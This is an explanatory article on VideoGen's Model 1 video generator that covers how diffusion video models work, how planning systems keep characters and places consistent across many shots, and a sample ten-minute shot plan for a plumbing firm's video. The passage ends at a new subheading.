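# VideoGen Model 1, an AI model for multi-shot videos up to ten minutes long

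## VideoGen and the basics of AI video

VideoGen, a San Francisco company backed by the startup accelerator Y Combinator, released its first video generation model, Model 1, in October 2026. It opened a $1 million pool of free credits at launch. Model 1 turns text prompts and images into multi-shot videos up to ten minutes long. A shot is a continuous stretch of video between two cuts, and a multi-shot video joins several shots and keeps the people, places and story consistent between them.

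For most of its short history VideoGen made no video models at all. It sold software that wrote scripts and edited stock footage, and later it passed its customers' requests on to models from other companies. (GMI Cloud, a seller of computing power, has an unrelated product of the same name, in open beta since July 2025.)

### The company and its first product

Anton Koenig and David Grossman met at a tennis academy in middle school and built VideoGen in their college dorm rooms. Koenig, the chief executive, dropped out of a computer science degree at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to work on it full-time. Grossman, the chief technology officer, studied computer science and applied mathematics at Brown. They joined Y Combinator's Summer 2024 batch, and VideoGen says the accelerator's president, Garry Tan, became their primary partner. In a comment on *VideoGen (YC S24)*, Tan's launch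 listing on the product-voting site Product Hunt, Koenig wrote that the pair had funded the start with savings from internships at Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

VideoGen's own user counts have risen quickly, though they measure slightly different things. In their 2024 Y Combinator launch post, *VideoGen*, the founders reported over 1 million users in under a year. By March 2026, a hiring notice carried by Zero G Talent put the number at over 3 million registered users in more than 190 countries. In November 2026, VideoGen's product page *Seedance 2.5 AI Video Generator* claimed that "over 5 million creators and teams" trusted the company, wording it had also used in August. Registered users may not be active or paying, and in the 2024 post the founders put their customers in the thousands.

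Those early users signed up for a product that turns a prompt into a narrated video with captions. If a plumbing firm wants a two-minute video about heat pumps for its website, for example, someone there types a prompt and can add material about the company and its brand. The software writes a script, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud in one of over 100 languages and accents. The software then picks relevant, copyright-free footage, edits it to match the narration and adds captions. The result opens as a timeline in a web-based editor, where the firm can swap a picture, upload its own music or change the caption style.

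Software generated the words and the voice in that video, but the pictures already existed, and the program only had to find them and put them in order. This was a sensible choice in 2024. Tony Han, an early user who commented under Tan's listing, praised the reliance on existing assets because AI-generated video was not yet ready for mass use without some tweaking. He thought a library of 3 million items would supply plenty of background footage. Stock footage works less well when a video tells a story, because a library that has footage of a plumber will rarely have the same plumber in eight different scenes, wearing the firm's uniform.

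By late August 2026 the software had reached version 3.4. VideoGen lists a rebuilt editor and seven guided workflows in version 3.2, real-time collaboration in 3.3, and in 3.4 an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to VideoGen directly. These releases improved the process of assembling videos, and by then the company was also using generated video as source material.

### Clips from other companies' models

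On these services, a clip is the video that a model returns from one generation request. It may hold one shot or several. VideoGen added clips to its product through routing, which means it forwards each customer's request to one of several underlying models. It did not train a model of its own to make them. In August 2026 VideoGen's *AI models* listed fifteen video models, all from other companies, including Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora and Kling AI. According to the page, the choice among them depends on VideoGen's internal evaluations, compliance requirements and the user's intent. The page does not specify their relative weight.

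Customers could use Seedance 2.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, this way, for example. According to VideoGen, it generates up to 30 seconds of video with sound in a single pass, meaning one run of the model. For longer videos it offers extension, which generates the next stretch of video from the end of the previous one. A customer can also supply up to 50 references: 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. A reference image sets how a person, object, place or style should look, so the plumbing firm could show its own uniform.

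Customers control quality mainly by choosing one of four tiers. Low is the fastest and cheapest and suits drafts, Standard is the default, High is for material the customer means to publish, and Max is for the most detailed and polished clips. These names refer to levels of service, not models. According to *Generate video clip*, VideoGen's reference page for developers, a request can include a text prompt, an opening frame, reference files, a line of dialogue, a length from 1 to 30 seconds and a quality tier. It has no field for the model because VideoGen picks the model itself.

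This lets the company move a tier to a better model without customers changing any code, but a customer who sends the same request in March and September may get videos from two different models. Before Model 1, VideoGen's picture quality was that of whichever supplier's model the router had picked.

VideoGen also uses the tier names for its agents, the programs that plan scripts and storyboards and carry out edits. The agents' Low, Standard, High and Max settings determine which model does the planning, and are separate from the clip settings that control how the pictures are generated. VideoGen's *Claude Fable powers Max mode* explains that at Max the agents run on Claude Fable, a language model from Anthropic.

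For longer videos, the developer page refers users to a different workflow, script-to-video, which assembles several scenes with narration, captions and music. Ten minutes of wholly generated footage requires at least 20 clips at the maximum length of 30 seconds, or 75 clips at eight seconds each. The router treats each clip as a separate request, so the prompts and references must include any details that should match between clips, or a person has to fix mismatches in the editor.

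VideoGen's first model of its own could change that arrangement. As a buyer of other companies' clips, VideoGen could choose among suppliers and write better requests, but the suppliers decided how long a clip could be, what the models trained on and how much of an earlier scene a model could take into account. With its own model, VideoGen can make those decisions itself, though it also takes on the expense of getting them right. It has kept the router, which the developer page still described on 1 December 2026, with the 30-second limit and no mention of Model 1.

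### How a video model works

VideoGen has not disclosed Model 1's design, but most published video models share a basic approach that explains why long videos are so hard to generate.

The first step is compression. A five-second video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 16 frames per second has 80 frames and about 221 million color values, far too many for a large network to handle one by one. A trained network called an encoder compresses the video into a much smaller set of numbers that keeps the details a viewer would notice if they were missing. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* (2025) traces this design to image generators, which first encode a picture (in effect, a one-frame video) and then do all the generating in the compressed space. The model processes this compressed video in small units called tokens. If each token covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, a common ratio,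 the five-second video becomes 72,000 tokens.

The second step is diffusion, which creates video by removing noise. During training, engineers take real compressed videos, mix random noise into them and train a network to estimate what they mixed in. *Goku* (2025), a published family of image and video models, uses a variant called rectified flow, whose arithmetic is short enough to write out. Let v be the compressed video, n pure noise of the same size, and t a number between 0 and 1. The training input is

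x = (1 − t)·v + t·n

so at t = 0 the network gets a clean video, at t = 1 nothing but noise, and in between a mixture. From x, t and a text description, the network has to predict the difference n − v, which is the direction that leads from the video to the noise.

To generate something new, the software runs this backward. It fills all the tokens with random numbers, then repeatedly gets the network's predicted difference and subtracts a small part of it, a fiftieth if there are 50 steps. A single large step would be quicker but works badly, because from pure noise the network's best prediction is a blur, roughly the average of all the videos that would fit the prompt. A small step toward that blur leaves a faint trace of one particular video, which narrows the next prediction, and the steps continue until only one video is left. Developers can change the number of steps, the number of frames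 and the frame rate, as Modular's *Video generation* shows. The length of the video is the number of frames divided by the frame rate.

The prompt guides each of these steps. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, which the network takes in along with the noisy tokens. Many systems strengthen the prompt's effect by making two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference. For a prompt about rain, the difference is roughly what makes a video rainier. The same process can also produce sound. The model in the SkyReels Team's *SkyReels-V4* (2026) has one branch for video and another for synchronized audio, and both use the same text encoder.

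A mechanism called attention lets the network update each token using information from the others. The network computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores a token's query against the keys of all the tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and updates the token with the weighted sum of the values. For example, a token that covers a sleeve in the last frame can put most of its weight on tokens that cover the same coat in the first frame. If the coat was red there, the sleeve will probably come out red, but attention doesn't guarantee it. The network has only learned from its training videos that coats tend to keep their color.

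After the last step, a decoder reverses the compression and restores full frames. It works from the tokens, so if the coat changes color in the tokens, the coat will change color in the video too.

Attention also makes long videos computationally demanding. It relates every token to every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs. At the size in the example, ten minutes of video would come to 8.64 million tokens, with 120 times as many tokens and 14,400 times as many pairs as five seconds. Designers can reduce the number of pairs by compressing the video more or by letting tokens attend to only part of it, but some later frames then have less information about the earlier video.

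This is the technical basis for the difference between a single pass and extension. In a single pass, a standard diffusion model removes the noise from all the frames in parallel. The end of the clip can therefore shape the beginning as much as the beginning shapes the end, which helps consistency. However, the viewer sees nothing until the whole sequence is complete, as gen-ai.news' *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) notes in a summary of work at the video company Runway. Memory and computing time also limit the length of the sequence.

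Extension gets around the limit on video length by continuing a video forward in time. Sand AI's *MAGI-1* (2025) presents a model designed to work this way, which predicts video as a series of chunks, each a fixed number of consecutive frames. It is trained with less noise on earlier chunks and more on later ones, so the beginning of a video can be ready to watch while the rest is still being generated. Such a model can in principle keep extending a video for as long as there is compute to run it. But each new chunk builds on the model's earlier output, including its mistakes, and later chunks can't correct earlier ones.

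Neither method produces a multi-shot video by itself, since a long clip may be a single shot. To make a multi-shot video, a model has to learn what should stay the same across a cut and what should change. *Long Context Tuning for Video Generation* (2025) starts with models that make single shots and trains them further on a context that covers a whole scene. The tuned models could produce coherent multi-shot scenes and also extend a shot. *HoloCine* (Meng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) generates all the shots of a scene together and ties each part of the prompt to its own shot.

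*A Survey on Long Video Storytelling Generation* (Elmoghany, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) put the limit of the best video generation methods at 5 to 16 seconds and found that characters and scene layouts became hard to keep consistent beyond that. Seedance 2.5 has since reached 30 seconds in a single pass. Model 1's ten-minute maximum is twenty times that length, and VideoGen has not disclosed whether the model reaches it by extending clips, generating many shots together, or both.

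## What Model 1 takes in and what it produces

VideoGen announced Model 1 in October 2026, but its published summary of the announcement doesn't give the exact day.

In a short summary, VideoGen says the model needs only one prompt to make "finished videos" that can run for ten minutes. It also describes "thinking and creative direction" as built in. The company projects costs more than 50% below those of comparable models.

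The summary doesn't give the resolution or frame rate, whether the video comes with speech, music and captions, or how long it takes to generate. Anyone planning to use the model for a client would want to know these things. VideoGen's documentation covers most of them for its other tools, and knowing those tools makes the announcement's wording easier to interpret. But the documentation doesn't mention Model 1, which may be able to do more or less than the older tools.

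### Prompts and images

Model 1 accepts text and images. A video generator can use an image as the opening frame or as a reference, and VideoGen's existing clip tool has a separate input for each. An opening image becomes the clip's first frame, while a reference image guides the clip's appearance and doesn't have to appear in any particular frame. If the user also supplies a reference video, the opening image guides the clip's appearance too, and the first frame may not match it exactly.

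VideoGen's *Prompt to video clip* describes a related tool with an extra step. It first generates a still picture from the prompt and any reference images, then animates that picture. The references therefore affect the video only through its opening frame. If the plumbing firm supplies a photo of its van but the van isn't in that frame, the tool has to invent the van's appearance when it drives into view.

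How Model 1 uses images matters more in a longer video. An opening frame fixes the start of one shot, but a ten-minute video may have a hundred shots, and a firm's uniform, for example, has to be right in every shot that shows it. To help much with this, Model 1 would need to use images as references throughout the video. The summary does not explain how it uses images or how many it accepts.

Besides writing a prompt and choosing a quality tier, users of the clip tool can set the aspect ratio, which is 16:9 by default, and ask for up to 100 results per request. If they leave the length blank, the software estimates how much time the dialogue or action needs. Until fairly recently, according to VideoGen's release notes, a blank length meant six seconds, and the tool rejected spoken clips that ran longer.

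Filling ten minutes from one prompt is harder than estimating the length of a clip. At a typical 150 words a minute, ten minutes of continuous narration takes about 1,500 words. If someone at the plumbing firm types 30 words about heat pumps, the software has to write almost all of the script and decide what to show with it. The company's phrase "thinking and creative direction" probably refers to this work.

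### Thinking and creative direction

In language models, "thinking" usually means the text that a model writes to work through a task before it answers. VideoGen already uses the word this way in its *Credit rate card*, which has a separate line for thinking tokens in messages to its agents. These tokens are small pieces of text, not video.

In advertising and film, creative direction means deciding on the look and tone of a piece. In a short video, it also covers who appears in each shot and where the camera goes. The announcement most likely means that the software determines these details from the prompt before it generates any pictures.

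VideoGen's app did something similar before Model 1. In August 2026 it included a workflow that started from a content outline, a document much like a creative brief. An agent researched the subject, edited the outline, then planned and built the whole video. The new claim in October was that this planning is built into a video model.

"Built in" could mean that one network both plans and generates the video, or that a language model writes a plan and passes it to a separate video model, with both sold under one name. VideoGen has not specified which design it uses. Users might not notice the difference until the plan is wrong. They could read and correct a written plan before paying for any video, but a plan inside a single network may exist only as numbers.

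### What counts as a finished video

In its documentation, VideoGen fairly consistently treats a clip straight from a video model as unfinished. VideoGen's *Introduction*, written for developers, describes a finished video as one with visuals, narration and captions, which a workflow assembles into a project. Similarly, VideoGen's *The Best AI Video Models in 2026* explains that generated clips become complete videos once workflows add narration, captions, music and editing.

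If the company meant the same thing in October, a ten-minute Model 1 video is probably an assembled project. The limits in the developer documentation support this reading. VideoGen raised the maximum scene length in its storyboard workflow from 20 to 30 seconds, and as of 1 December the release notes listed nothing longer. That limit would be odd if Model 1 could generate several minutes in one run, though VideoGen may not have connected the model to the workflow yet.

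There is some evidence for the other reading. According to the announcement, the model does the whole job, and a model can make cuts without an editor's help. VideoGen notes that Kling v3, for example, can put up to six camera cuts in a single 15-second clip. Assembly still seems more likely, but we can't be sure from the summary.

It is unknown whether Model 1 videos include stock footage or the output of other companies' models. A project could mix sources, for example by combining scenes of a plumber generated by Model 1 with a stock clip of the town. VideoGen could still do this in November, when it described routing AI requests across more than 20 models.

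Whether Model 1 returns an assembled project or one continuous file matters to customers mainly when they edit. In an assembled project, each shot sits separately on the timeline, so a user can replace a bad one and keep the rest. VideoGen advertises that users of its storyboard workflow can adjust individual sections without restarting the whole production. If Model 1 returns one continuous file, the user has to cut out the bad shot or generate something to cover it.

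Other edits would work either way. VideoGen's *Getting started* lists background music, logo overlays, caption changes and open-ended instructions in plain language. The API can also translate the speech in a video into several languages, with a separate editable video for each. It can restyle an existing video from a prompt while keeping its length, timing and cuts.

### Sound, resolution and waiting time

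Sound is harder to get right in an assembled video than in a single clip. In the existing clip tool, a user can supply the exact line a person should speak and describe the voice, and the model generates the speech with matching lip movements. The user can also supply a recording instead. VideoGen warns that a clip may contain sound even when the audio option is off.

A separate option keeps music out of the clip but allows speech and environmental sound. VideoGen recommends it to users who plan to add music later. If 20 clips each had their own music, the tune would change every 30 seconds. Using a single track for the whole project avoids this problem, as would having Model 1 generate the music for all ten minutes together.

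VideoGen's editor exports at anything from 480p to 4K, but the export resolution is a poor guide to picture quality because it can be higher than the resolution the model generated. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so if the model generates at 720p, the software has to fill in the other eight-ninths by enlarging the picture. The result may look smoother on a large screen, but enlarging won't make a blurred label on a boiler readable.

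VideoGen tells developers to expect a finished video in a few seconds to several minutes, but doesn't say what length of video that range applies to. Ten minutes of newly generated footage could well take longer to produce than a narrated slideshow, which the same documentation also counts as a finished video.

### Who can use it

The announcement summary doesn't name an eligible plan, but VideoGen's existing rules suggest that Model 1 needs a paid one. Koenig writes in *Credits and usage overview* that video clips and avatars require the Pro plan at every quality tier. If the same rule applies to Model 1, free credits alone wouldn't be enough to try it.

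It is also unclear whether developers can use the model. The API's release notes had no entry for it on 1 December, at most about two months after the launch. Developers can't choose a model by name, so the router could in principle send a request to Model 1 without their knowing. But the clip tool returns no more than 30 seconds of video per request, so a developer who wants the advertised ten minutes would need a longer workflow, if any of those use Model 1.

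VideoGen's own ranking of video models doesn't help much either. On 22 November it covered ten models, all from other companies. The page still used benchmark scores from August, so Model 1 may have been missing because the company hadn't updated the page, rather than because it thought the model didn't belong there.

### How VideoGen made the model

VideoGen has not disclosed Model 1's architecture, size or training data. It also hasn't said whether it trained the model from scratch or adapted an existing one. The phrase "first AI video generation model" could describe either.

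Training from scratch means starting with a network of random numbers and teaching it everything from video, including how people walk and how water falls. Adapting means starting with a network that has already learned this. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, and let others build on them. Alibaba, for example, released the weights of Wan 2.7 under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use and modification.

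Adapting an existing model would be sensible for a small company. *Long Context Tuning* used models adapted this way to make its multi-shot scenes. An adapted model tends to inherit the original's strengths and weaknesses, so if VideoGen took this route, some of what customers like or dislike about Model 1's pictures is another company's work, as it would be under routing.

Without knowing where the training data came from, a business can't judge how likely someone is to object to what the model produces. VideoGen has worked with stock footage for years, but it may not have trained Model 1 on that footage, because a license to show a clip in a video doesn't necessarily cover training a model on it.

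### Ownership, likenesses and watermarks

VideoGen's founders made a simpler promise about their older product, offering "copyright-free footage" in their 2024 launch post on Y Combinator's site. Garry Tan extended the phrase to the finished videos in an endorsement that VideoGen still displayed in November 2026.

The phrase "copyright-free" was loose even for stock footage, since most stock clips have a copyright owner who licenses them for use in other people's videos. In April 2026 VideoGen's *Choose a plan that's right for you* listed downloads from iStock, which sells such licenses. In practice, the phrase meant that customers wouldn't have to negotiate with the owner of each clip.

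Generated footage may have no owner. US law grants copyright only to works with a human author, so anyone, including the plumbing firm's competitors, may be free to copy footage made from a prompt alone. Human editing can give the video as a whole copyright protection. Even footage without an owner can lead to a dispute if a generated character resembles one that belongs to a film studio.

The same plan list included "Full commercial use rights", but VideoGen can't give permission on behalf of a studio or a person whose face appears in a video. The list also predates Model 1 by about six months. The announcement summary has no terms on who owns the new model's videos or on the use of real people's likenesses.

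The existing clip tool accepts photos as references and voice recordings for lip-sync, so a user could combine them to make a real person appear to speak on camera. VideoGen applies a content policy to clips, and developers can choose how the software handles a rejection, but the tool's reference page doesn't explain what the policy forbids.

A watermark could show viewers where a video came from. VideoGen adds one to clips by default unless the account has a Pro plan, and Pro users can choose to add it. According to Koenig's help article, only Pro accounts can generate clips, so most clips have no VideoGen watermark. If Model 1 follows the same rules, its videos will have one only when the person making them turns it on.

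## How a prompt becomes a plan of shots

Suppose the plumbing firm writes a two-sentence prompt for a ten-minute video: "Show our plumber replacing a family's old gas boiler with a heat pump. Keep it warm and honest, and end on the first cold morning." The prompt specifies the job, the tone and the ending, but not who the plumber is, what the house looks like, what anyone says or where the camera goes in any of a hundred shots.

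Many real prompts are vaguer still. The Chinese tech outlet 智东西, in *实测智象视频模型* (2026), noted that professional prompts are hard to write and that users often type one casual sentence. A video model fills the gaps with whatever its training makes likely. This does little harm in a single clip, where any believable plumber will do. But if the software fills the gaps separately for each shot, the plumber may be a man of sixty in shot 12 and a woman of thirty in shot 13. Both shots fit the prompt, but the firm can't use them together.

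Published systems avoid this by making the shared choices once, before they generate any video. They write a shot plan, an ordered list of shots with the content, length, camera and sound for each.

### From prompt to shot list

A language model first expands the prompt into a story. *ViMax* (2026), for example, turns whatever the user typed into a screenplay with a fixed format. For the plumbing firm, this step might invent a family of four and a boiler that fails in January. If the story leaves out the cold morning, every later step will too, so catching a missing event here avoids the most rework.

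The next step divides the story into scenes. *InfinityStory* (2026) does this with two agents. The first takes a short description of the story, along with the characters' names, pictures and descriptions, and returns chapters, each with a plot summary, a list of the characters involved and a time such as "Day 1, Morning". The second agent splits the chapters into scenes and gives each one a location, an emotional tone, key props, sound cues and notes on camerawork. It copies the location's name and description exactly from a shared record, because a kitchen described as "cozy" in one scene and "narrow" in another may well come out as two different kitchens.

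Then each scene becomes a list of shots. In *CaT-Movie* (2026), every shot has a location, an action, a suggested length and, where useful, an opening composition. Each shot also has camera settings for angle, movement and shot size (how much of the scene fits in the frame). Other systems add speech and sound at this stage.

A shot list with every field filled in can still be dull, for example if it has a hundred six-second shots of a man talking at the same distance from the camera. *InfinityStory* alternates between shots that tell the story and shots that move characters in or out, which makes the shots easier to join but could give a long video a mechanical rhythm. *Camera Artist* (2026) found fragmented stories and weak camera control in earlier systems. It writes shots recursively to keep the story connected, then revises their descriptions to add film technique.

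Planners can also specify shots that the generator can't make. A language model may write a 40-second walk through the house when the video model stops at 30 seconds, or a close-up of a pressure gauge with numbers that the video model can't render legibly. The planner can detect these problems only if it receives the results from the software that tried to carry out its plan. *WeVisCut* (Deng, 2026) presents an editing system that keeps a shared record of the production, so that feedback from each tool informs later decisions and repairs.

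Deng's system also suggests that planning doesn't require a very large model. Deng reconstructed the editing choices behind 3,750 finished videos, then replayed the choices to check them. This produced over 130,000 training examples for a 9-billion-parameter model. On a 100-task test, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5, a large language model from Anthropic, while generating about 3% as many text tokens per minute of successful video.

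Along with the shots, the planner lists the people, places and objects that recur. *CaT-Movie* uses a language model to write this list and record any changes, and ordinary code to look up the relevant facts for each shot. The code doesn't lose recorded facts, but it can only use what the language model wrote down. If the language model fails to record that the plumber took the boiler off the wall in shot 54, the code will still place it on the wall in shot 56.

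Finally, the system writes a self-contained prompt for each shot. A prompt like "She returns to the same kitchen" wouldn't work because it doesn't specify the character or the kitchen.

Some video models now do part of this work themselves. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026) describes a test of MAGI-2, the successor to Sand AI's MAGI-1. The testers supplied a video game screenshot and a short prompt, without timings, for a car chase by the beach in Miami. The model worked out a sensible sequence of camera moves for one continuous 30-second shot. That is impressive, but a shot this short doesn't require the model to keep characters' clothing consistent over several minutes.

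### Google Research's system

Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, a post from 24 September 2026, combines four papers into one framework. Co-Director plans a video and oversees its production, CANVAS makes a consistent still picture for each shot, A²RD generates a long video clip by clip, and VQQA finds faults in clips and rewrites their prompts. All four use existing video or image models without retraining them.

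*Co-Director* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around advertising, where a video has to tell a story and show the right product to the right audience. One agent reads the request and labels the user's pictures. A second writes a creative brief, a storyline and a storyboard, and makes reference images for anything the user didn't supply. A third generates an opening frame for each shot, animates it, and produces one soundtrack for the whole video. The last agent joins everything together.

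The system checks its work at two points before it generates any video. A language model scores the storyline and, if the score is too low, rewrites the instructions and tries again. The system also checks all the opening frames together, because a face can look fine in each frame but change between them, and regenerates only the faulty frames.

Co-Director also searches for a good overall approach. It chooses among three advertising strategies, three ways of telling the story and four visual styles, or 36 combinations, and passes the choice to every agent. After each complete video, a model scores the three choices separately. The system picks the next combination with a method called UCB1, designed for gamblers' problems in which each option has an unknown payout. In its standard form, UCB1 gives each option the value

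average score + √(2 ln t / n)

where scores run from 0 to 1, t is the number of tries so far and n is how many of them used that option. The square root is large for options with few tries, so the method keeps exploring before it settles on a favorite. Co-Director makes only four videos per request, which is very few for this kind of search, so a language model first estimates which options will suit the product and audience.

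Song and colleagues tested the system on 400 scenarios with fictional products. It averaged 81.4 out of 100, against 68.5 for one run of a basic version and 75.7 for the best of four random choices. Veo 3.1 alone scored 63.6. In a separate comparison, the version without self-correction or search scored 67.2. Self-correction alone raised this to 68.2 and search alone to 69.4, but together they raised it to 79.0. Perhaps the search can't separate good ideas from bad ones until the pictures are good enough to show the difference.

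These scores came from Gemini 3 Pro, the same language model that wrote the plans. Human raters also scored Co-Director above Veo 3.1, by 3.96 to 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, but that gap is about 6% of the scale, while the gap in Gemini's scores was about 18%. The test videos had just four shots and lasted 12 seconds, a fiftieth of Model 1's maximum length.

A longer video needs a better record of what changes. *CANVAS* (Mondal, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes the plan as three lookup tables. One gives each character's appearance in each shot, another gives the location of each shot, and the third gives the state of each object. In the paper's example, Lena wears a blue dress in a museum, changes into a security jacket in shot 3 and is back in the dress by shot 5. A thief takes a golden artifact in shot 4, so shot 5 must show an empty case.

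The planner also accounts for what later shots will need. For example, if a character will need a fireplace in a later shot, the planner includes it in the first shot that shows the room.

When a shot continues the previous one, CANVAS gives the image model the previous frame and stored pictures of the characters. When the story returns to an earlier place from a new angle, it supplies a stored picture of the place instead of the previous frame. It then makes several candidate images, checks them with questions drawn from the plan, such as whether the case is empty, and keeps the best one. Making more than three candidates improved the results only a little.

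On a deliberately difficult test set, CANVAS scored 4.88 out of 5 for the consistency of places that reappear after a gap, while Gemini, given only the previous frame and a picture of the character, scored 3.83. CANVAS's lead on props was small, at 4.19 to 4.06. When Mondal and colleagues turned off planning for future events, prop consistency on another set of stories fell from 4.73 to 3.55, so looking ahead seems to matter. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred CANVAS to the strongest rival 68.3% of the time. These tests used still pictures, so they don't cover changes within a shot, such as a video model altering a jacket halfway through.

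The system in *A²RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the task VideoGen advertises, because it was tested on videos up to ten minutes long. It starts from a storyline, which it can be given or write itself, and makes reference images for the main characters and places. Then it generates the video one clip at a time.

For each clip, the system first looks up what earlier clips established. Its memory holds the earlier clips, their first and last frames, and a written record of characters, positions and camera movement. If the scene continues, the system gives the video model only a first frame, and the model generates the action from there. If the story moves somewhere new, the system usually makes a last frame too, and the model fills in the motion between the two.

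A language model that can view images and video scores each new frame on eight criteria and each clip on up to ten. It can edit one fault in a frame, or rewrite the prompt and start again. The process stops when the average score reaches 9 out of 10 or after two rounds. With three candidates per round, the system can generate up to six frames and six videos for one clip. It then saves the best candidate to memory and moves on.

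On one-minute videos, A²RD scored 0.90 out of 1 for story coherence, compared with 0.75 for the best rival, which used simple extension. For character consistency, A²RD scored 0.74, while clips that Do and colleagues generated separately from their scene descriptions scored 0.27. A written scene list is therefore not enough without a way to carry facts between clips. Extra attempts don't explain all of A²RD's improvement. When the researchers gave a rival with its own memory system the same number of tries, its average consistency rose from 0.65 to 0.71, below A²RD's 0.78.

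One experiment shows why consistency is a poor goal by itself. When the system always fixed the last frame, less happened in the videos. This made characters and places slightly more consistent, but lowered story coherence from 0.90 to 0.71.

For longer videos, Do and colleagues had a model look for obvious inconsistencies that the story didn't explain. The share of clips without one fell as the videos got longer:

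| | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Places | 91.8% | 84.0% |
| Objects | 95.0% | 91.5% |

The five-minute videos had 40 clips each. At that rate, a ten-minute video would have 80, and about 13 of them would show an obviously wrong place. The real number is probably higher, because the model that checked the clips was set up to ignore subtle errors and agreed with the researchers' own checks 80% of the time. The ten-minute test also included only ten videos. This is still good performance for a difficult task, but at six attempts per clip, a ten-minute video could take 480 generations.

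Seven human raters scored A²RD at 4.68 out of 5 on one-minute videos, compared with 3.93 for the best competing system. They gave their lowest scores to the transitions between clips.

*VQQA* (Song, Pfister and Song, 2026) improves a clip by asking questions about it. One agent writes the questions, such as how many fish there are if the prompt calls for three. A second agent scores the clip on each question, and a third rewrites the prompt to fix the lowest scores. Repeated rewriting can drift from what the user wanted, so a separate check compares every version with the original prompt and picks the best. The process ends when a clip reaches the target score or further rounds stop helping.

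With CogVideoX-5B, a fairly small open model, VQQA raised the average score on a test of complex prompts from 41.9% to 53.5%. Generating five clips and choosing the best reached at most 48.7%. VQQA works on single clips, so it can detect that a fish is missing but not that the fish has changed color since the last scene.

The four papers test their components separately, so we can't add up their gains. All four indicate that checking helps most before a clip is made, because correcting a story or a still picture takes much less work than correcting a finished clip and keeps the error out of everything that follows. *MUSE* (2026) similarly treats the plan as a set of constraints, checks the pictures and sound against them during production, and corrects the parts that break them.

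### What HiDream and Magic Hour disclosed

HiDream's V1 model analyzes the user's request before generating anything, according to HiDream.ai's *全球AI視頻模型第一梯隊再添中國力量* (2026). It sets the length of each shot, the scene, the characters' condition, their actions and expressions, the framing, the camera movement, the dialogue and the background sound. 凤凰网科技's *智象未来发布首款物理规律导向视频模型HD-V1，双榜跻身全球第一梯队* (2026) also mentions focal length, which affects how wide the view is and how close the background seems.

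This list is much the same as in the research systems, but it also includes speech and sound because V1 generates them together with the pictures. V1 also chooses the video's total length, between 5 and 20 seconds, to suit the action. HiDream says that models with a preset length often keep the video running with little happening after the action ends, or slow the action down to fill the time.

HiDream hasn't published a test of the planner by itself, so it is hard to know how much the planner contributes to V1's results. Planning a twenty-second video is also much easier than planning a ten-minute one. For longer videos, HiDream has a separate agent, vivago R1, which writes a storyline and a storyboard script before it makes the video, according to 钛媒体's *智象未来发布全球首个无限时长创作智能体vivago R1* (2026).

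Magic Hour (2026), a video platform, announced a simpler workflow in January. A user types a prompt, and the software writes an ordered shot plan, generates each segment with Sora 2 or Veo 3.1, and assembles a video of up to 60 seconds. Users can also start from a reference image, and the software keeps selected visual details from it throughout the video. The company didn't say what each entry in the plan contains, or whether users can edit the plan before the software generates the segments.

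Magic Hour's workflow shows that a company can sell multi-shot videos made from a single prompt without its own video model, if it has a planner, some continuity controls and access to other companies' models.

### A ten-minute plan for the plumbing firm

The plan below illustrates how the firm's two sentences could become 100 shots averaging six seconds each. Its format is not Model 1's, which VideoGen hasn't published.

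| Scene | Shots | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The boiler fails on a winter night | 1–12 | 66 s |
| Dana, the plumber, inspects the house | 13–30 | 120 s |
| The family decides at the kitchen table | 31–40 | 72 s |
| Dana and her apprentice, Sam, remove the boiler | 41–56 | 80 s |
| They install the heat pump | 57–80 | 132 s |
| Dana explains the controls | 81–90 | 64 s |
| The first cold morning | 91–100 | 66 s |

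Shots 55 to 57 cross from one scene to the next, which is where facts easily get lost:

| | Shot 55 | Shot 56 | Shot 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5:27–5:34 | 5:34–5:38 | 5:38–5:44 |
| Place | Utility room, late morning | Utility room, moments later | Path beside the house, overcast |
| Camera | Medium shot from the hallway, moving back | Close-up of the wall, still | Wide shot from low down, moving in slowly |
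| Action | Dana and Sam carry out the old boiler | Dust settles where the boiler hung | Dana kneels and cuts the straps on the new heat pump |
| Speech | Dana: "Mind the door frame. That's nineteen years of hot water." | None | Narrator: "The new unit goes outside, where it takes heat from the air." |
| Sound | Heavy footsteps | Footsteps fading | Wind, a strap snapping |
| Facts to carry over | The boiler is off the wall and has a dented corner. Dana's right cuff has a black stain. | The wall has a pale patch and four capped pipes. | The old boiler lies by the gate. Dana's cuff is still stained. Sam is at the van. |

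The fields limit one another. For example, the narrator's 12 words in shot 57 take almost five seconds at 150 words a minute, so a longer sentence would need a longer shot.

The prompt for shot 57 then has to repeat everything the video model needs: "Wide shot from low down, moving in slowly. Late morning, overcast. A gravel path beside a red-brick house. Dana, about 45, with short gray hair and a navy jacket with a black stain on the right cuff, kneels by a new white heat pump on a pallet. An old white boiler with a dented corner lies by the gate." The stain first appeared in an earlier shot, and the brick first appeared in the opening view of the house.

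Later shots also determine some of what earlier shots must show. If viewers see the side of the house in shot 3, it needs an empty space where the heat pump will go. The boiler should already have its dent in shot 5 so that viewers recognize it when they see it by the gate. A system that plans each shot only when it gets there can't arrange this, which is a good reason to finish the plan first.

VideoGen hasn't confirmed whether Model 1's "thinking and creative direction" includes any of these steps, such as writing a shot list, keeping track of details like Dana's cuff or checking the results against a plan.

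## How a video stays consistent across many shots

Published systems don't generate all ten minutes in a single pass, although that would be the most direct way to give Dana the same face in shot 1 and shot 100. Attention would connect every shot to every other, so the model could set her appearance for the whole video at once. Some rough arithmetic shows why these systems take a different approach.

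### The size of a ten-minute video

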